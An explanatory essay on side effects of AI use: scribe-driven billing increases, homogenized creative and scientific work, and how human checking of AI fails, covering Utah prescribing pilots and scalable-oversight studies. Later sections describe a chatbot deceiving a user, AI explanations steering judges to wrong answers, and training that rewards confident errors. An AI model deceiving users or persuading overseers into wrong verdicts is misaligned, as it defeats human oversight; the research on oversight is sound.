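AI scribes are meant to save doctors time by listening to medical consultations and drafting the notes, which the doctors check and sign. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) describes a study of five American academic health systems. Doctors with a scribe spent 13 to 16 fewer minutes on records per eight-hour session, or about 3% of the session, but did not spend significantly less time on records after hours.

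The note is also the basis for the bill. In the United States, doctors' fees depend largely on relative value units, which reflect how much work a service involves. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, again using difference-in-differences. Doctors with a scribe billed for 1.81 more units a week, or 5.8%, and saw 0.8 more patients a week, or 2.8%. About half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing more for each visit. At Medicare rates, the increase is worth about $3,044 per doctor per year, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* from Becker's Physician Leadership.

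Seeing more patients is a benefit. Whether the higher bill per visit is a problem depends on why it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors had provided more care or had only documented it more fully. Doctors may previously have billed too little because they lacked time to write everything down. In that case, patients get the same care as before and insurers now pay the correct price. If instead the notes make patients look sicker than they are, insurers pay too much, and their customers eventually pay higher premiums.

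Insurers did not reject a larger share of the claims. UCSF, the lead author's university, suggests this means the AI-written notes met insurers' standards. But the rejection rate is a weak test of whether the bills were right, because insurers normally check a bill against the documentation, and a fuller note supports a larger bill whether or not the patient needed more care.

Hospitals use AI in medical coding, which turns a patient's record into billing codes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025, as Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Software can find some of these diagnoses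 in a single laboratory result. The insurers say they found no matching change in the care that patients received.

TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that hospitals recorded more cases of anaemia in maternity care, but many of the women never had a transfusion or any other appropriate treatment. Insurers put the extra cost at about $22 million from 2023 to 2024.

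The American Hospital Association says the $942 million analysis lacks the context needed to judge how these tools affect quality or spending. According to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, the companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead of AI. Each side has money at stake, and GAO, the US government's auditor, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain. However, Axios reports that insurers and healthcare providers in a joint working group agreed that bills now describe patients' care as more complex than before.

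A hospital could find out much of what is in dispute by checking whether patients with an added diagnosis received any treatment for it, and by comparing a random sample of AI-written notes with recordings of the consultations. But it has little reason to do so, because it earns more from larger bills. Insurers have more incentive to check, but they usually can't hear the consultations. Some have responded by reducing payments. If they do this for every doctor, those who write their own notes will earn less for the same work.

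### When everyone gets the same help

Some side effects appear only when more than one person uses AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers found their stories more creative than those by writers without AI ideas, but the stories were also more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a brainstorming experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas overlapped more because ChatGPT proposed similar ideas to different people.

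The loss grows faster than the number of users. Suppose that two stories are unusually alike only if both writers took their ideas from the same AI:

| Writers using the AI | Pairs of stories that are unusually alike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |

Almost nobody would notice the loss of variety at first, but it becomes serious once most people use the AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports the same general pattern. When everyone who used AI worked with the same agent, their work improved and took less effort, but variety across the group fell as more people adopted it. This loss mostly affects readers. A writer who gives up AI to preserve variety loses all of its benefits but barely changes what readers can choose from.

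Some figures overstate the problem. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But that finding compares people with an AI working alone, and a person who writes with AI may still add a good deal of variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* notes that most of the studies it reviews have this limitation.

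How people and AI divide the writing probably affects what becomes similar. If everyone takes the plot from the same AI, the plots will converge, even if each person writes every sentence. The style may converge instead if people supply the plots and the AI does the wording. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* therefore treats sameness as a question of which stage of the writing to give to a person.

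A publisher or an advertising agency can detect the loss of variety by comparing pieces of work with one another, because rating each piece separately would show only the improvement. Even a small trial can reveal the loss. If ten employees use AI and ten don't, the agency can check whether the AI group's ideas are more alike than the other group's.

### More papers on fewer topics

Science may have a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. The data covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics, medicine and four other fields, according to Physics World. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers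 as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But it also links AI adoption to a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

Scientists who take up new methods early may also be more ambitious, better funded or in faster-moving fields, so the large numbers don't mean that AI tripled anyone's output. The evidence for narrowing is also correlational, and the study mainly concerns older kinds of AI because most of the period it covers came before chatbots. A narrower range can be reasonable for a while if scientists are concentrating on problems they can now solve.

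If the narrowing is real, a university would have trouble noticing it, because its own scientists publish more and get more citations, which universities usually reward. The people who would have benefited from research on the neglected topics lose out, perhaps decades later. A research funder sees applications from many universities, so it could track whether they are concentrating on fewer subjects and set money aside for the others.

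AI can broaden research as well as narrow it. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, which scientists otherwise have to work out through slow experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second, so scientists moved towards less-studied proteins. They still determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and used the predictions to help.

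One likely reason is that AlphaFold helped most with the proteins scientists knew least about. A predicted structure adds little for a protein whose structure is already known, but it can make a neglected protein practical to study. The division of labour also differed. AlphaFold did one well-defined step, and scientists still chose which proteins to study and what to ask about them, whereas the AI in the writing experiments supplied the ideas.

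AlphaFold also gives every laboratory the same answer, as a chatbot may give many writers the same plot. This does no harm when the answer is correct, because scientists want a protein's true structure rather than a variety of structures. But when a prediction is wrong, every laboratory that relies on it starts with the same mistake, so the experiments are still worth doing. The benefits have also not spread everywhere, as Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development has turned to the less-studied proteins.

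## People as checkers of AI output

Having a person check the work is the usual safeguard for AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

The safeguard works only if the checker finds the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited cases that did not exist. The lawyer who filed it missed this, and so did the trial court, which relied on the invented cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. The same paper cites a finding that AI-written medical summaries contained invented information in 1.47% of cases. A doctor would have to check about 68 such summaries to find one with invented information, so on most days skipping the check would make no difference to the result.

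People can also put effort into checking and look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on tasks where the researchers had planted a defect that caused no obvious failure, such as a mistake in how the program handled refunds. In the first round, more than 90% of participants did some further checking of the agent's work. The table follows all 71 attempts at tasks with a planted defect:

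| Step | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Worked on a task with a planted defect | 71 |
| Examined a risk related to what the task required | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Most of the failures came at the start, when people ran general checks that the defective program could pass, but they were still confident in the result.

### When the check becomes the metric

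Many laws and company policies require a person to review an AI system's decisions. The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that when governments use algorithms, people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such rules expect. He also argued that the rules make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, because a human reviewer makes it look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead make an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it in the way proposed.

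Reviews are meant to catch errors, but an inspector can confirm that a review took place much more easily than measure how many errors it caught. A hospital could produce 10,000 signed reviews without anyone knowing how many errors the reviewers caught. It can therefore fully meet a target for signed reviews while errors still reach patients.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But people who know about a bias can still have it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers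 must catch.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds conditions that depend on the employer. Overseers should know that they may overrule the AI, and their training should include cases where it is wrong. Overruling it should not hurt their careers. This is hard to ensure if the employer counts finished cases, because approving a case takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing an explanation and redoing the work.

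Even people who know the work well may hesitate to correct AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

An organization can plant errors in AI output to test whether its checkers catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A count of completed reviews would have shown only that the experts had checked everything.

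### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah temporarily waives some state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the human check loosens:

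| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest | Reviews a sample each week |

The check also serves a different purpose at each stage. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the physician can only correct it afterwards. In the third, the sample helps estimate how often the AI is wrong but does not help patients outside it.

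Loosening the check is reasonable if the earlier stages show that the AI is safe, but 100 patients can reveal only common problems. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 500, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients would be only 18%, and the chance of seeing none among the first 600 would still be 30%.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure depends on the clinicians as well as the AI. Suppose that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation:

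| | AI wrong | Share of errors caught | Agreement | Wrong treatments approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI, careful reviewers | 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| Worse AI, careless reviewers | 10% | 40% | 96% | 6% |

A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. If high agreement is the reason for loosening the check, careless reviewing will cause it to be loosened sooner. The state could avoid this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. It could also use reviewers with no ties to the company, since Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

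The pilot relies on legal liability as well as reviewers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the system's output. This gives the company a reason to prevent errors that no physician will see.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how a required check can help justify a system. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions, also under a review that loosens in three phases. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused because a physician still reviewed every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They invited the board to help monitor the pilot, including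 how often physicians agreed with the AI.

The officials' answer was sound for the first phase, but the board was worried about the later phases, which the answer barely covers. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon.

Doctronic analysed the first-phase cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI, and rated none of those it reported as more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a plan for clinicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Reviewing a set number in each class is a better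 test than reviewing one total across all drugs, because the AI could be safe with one class and not another.

### Judging systems better than the judge

AI developers also use human checks to train their systems. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Random mistakes in the ratings largely cancel out, but the model learns from systematic ones. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, for example, the model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flaws in reasoning among the sources of these systematic errors.

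The problem grows as AI takes on work that the people judging it could not do themselves. *Amplified oversight*, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people judge AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both meant to achieve complementarity. In *rater assistance*, an AI points out flaws in the output or does part of the rating. In *hybridization*, people and an AI rate the output separately, and a rule picks one of the two ratings for each case, much as in learning to defer.

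Xu, Dahmani and colleagues point out in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that if developers let an AI do all the judging, it may have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. Bridgers and colleagues add that people are the source of information about human values, so an action that no human would endorse, even after careful thought, can't be in line with those values.

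A reader objected that people are inconsistent, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were right. She accepted that they could check less once the AI had proved accurate, but warned that an AI might behave differently in use than in training. Her reply is a good reason to begin with human judges, but it doesn't explain how people could check predictions on questions too hard for them to judge.

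In 2025, Jain and colleagues tested both methods on fact-checking and found that people and AI together did better than either alone. Showing people the AI's output often helped little, but they relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without its verdict.

### A harder test with GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this success would extend to other tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of it right, and they used some of the remaining questions to set the routing rules. On the other 952, the results were:

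| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |

The gain over the AI amounts to about four questions, and the study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance.

Even a perfect routing rule could have added no more than about nine percentage points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. The actual rules achieved very little of that gain, because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules sent people at most about 7% of the questions.

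The researchers then tried to help people with 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which is less than one question below the people it helped.

People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but their 5.3-point improvement on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from people adopting correct AI answers, which makes them more accurate but adds nothing to a system that already has the AI's answers. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

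In the other kind of help, *subtask delegation*, the AI split each question into about nine parts and answered them. It asked people to answer the parts where its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers into a final one. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on facts that people could look up. But it lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and it failed on all three sets of deception tasks.

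The deception tasks failed because the AI split up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. As a result, the people helping never considered the question they were supposed to answer.

The gains and losses for each type of question are rough estimates because the samples were small. The subset contained only about 15 of the science questions, for example. People may also have contributed little to the gain on long texts, since they received only 0.5% of those subtasks. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Experts might correct more of an AI's errors, but a better model would make fewer errors for them to correct.

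### One average, two opposite effects

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test that October. Sampura Research led the work, with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, including Stanford. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In the study, 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items.

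Without help, the majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Other people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, and scored 61.7%. The help seems to have made almost no difference until the items are separated by whether Sonnet alone was right:

| | Share of items | People without help | People with Sonnet's help |
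|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Per 1,000 items, people with help got about 48 more right than people without help where Sonnet was right, and about 56 fewer where it was wrong. These effects nearly cancel in the average, but the second matters more for overseeing an AI, because only its wrong answers need correcting. Of the 347 items per 1,000 that Sonnet got wrong, people without help got 127 right and people with help got only 71.

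Shi and colleagues also tried a version of subtask delegation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A company that measured only overall accuracy would adopt this method and end up with people who are worse at catching its AI's mistakes.

In one item, a chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the item without help recognized this as deceptive. Sonnet's help included the correct reading, but also the argument that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know the user's gender. Two of the three people who saw both arguments chose the wrong answer.

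On one set of deception tasks, people picked from a list of Sonnet's answers. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time. They saw the answers in random order without Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to its first choice. Sonnet probably gave more convincing reasons for the answer it ranked first.

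The researchers did not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each condition. Sonnet also had no web search when it produced the suggestions, which may explain why help lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Xu and colleagues found that help did not improve people's accuracy where the AI was wrong, but they did not find that help reduced it. Both studies still found that people benefited most where the AI was already right.

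People working without help were useful partners despite their modest scores. Their answers correlated at 0.41 with the models', compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A perfect rule for choosing between people and Sonnet would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, even the best real rule for each did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always using the better partner.

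### What makes checking work

Checking works best when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded, so a court can decide without hearing from them. Reviewers must confirm that the creditor's documents meet certain requirements, such as showing who now owns the debt. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents, reviewers were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They could check the assistant's answers by opening the cited documents, which isn't possible when judging whether a chatbot is being deceptive.

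A checker also needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Someone who reads only the AI's explanation may treat it as independent support for the answer, a form of correlation neglect. A programmer can avoid this by writing tests from the customer's requirements instead of from the AI's code. If there is no such evidence, a checker who wants to catch the AI's errors is safer forming a judgment before seeing its answer.

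Both kinds of check take time. If an organization doubles the AI's output without adding reviewers, each item gets half as much attention. A better choice of AI can save some of that time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. When an agent takes hundreds of steps, nobody can approve every step, so reviewers need a record of what the agent did and a few points at which it must stop and wait for approval.

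Finally, the checker must be able to reject the AI's output, which requires both permission and someone else who can do the work. A clinic that has replaced its prescribing doctors with AI can't reject many prescriptions without leaving patients untreated, even if its rules allow it. Utah requires Doctronic's system to pass complex cases to a physician and lets patients ask for one, but this works only if enough physicians are available.
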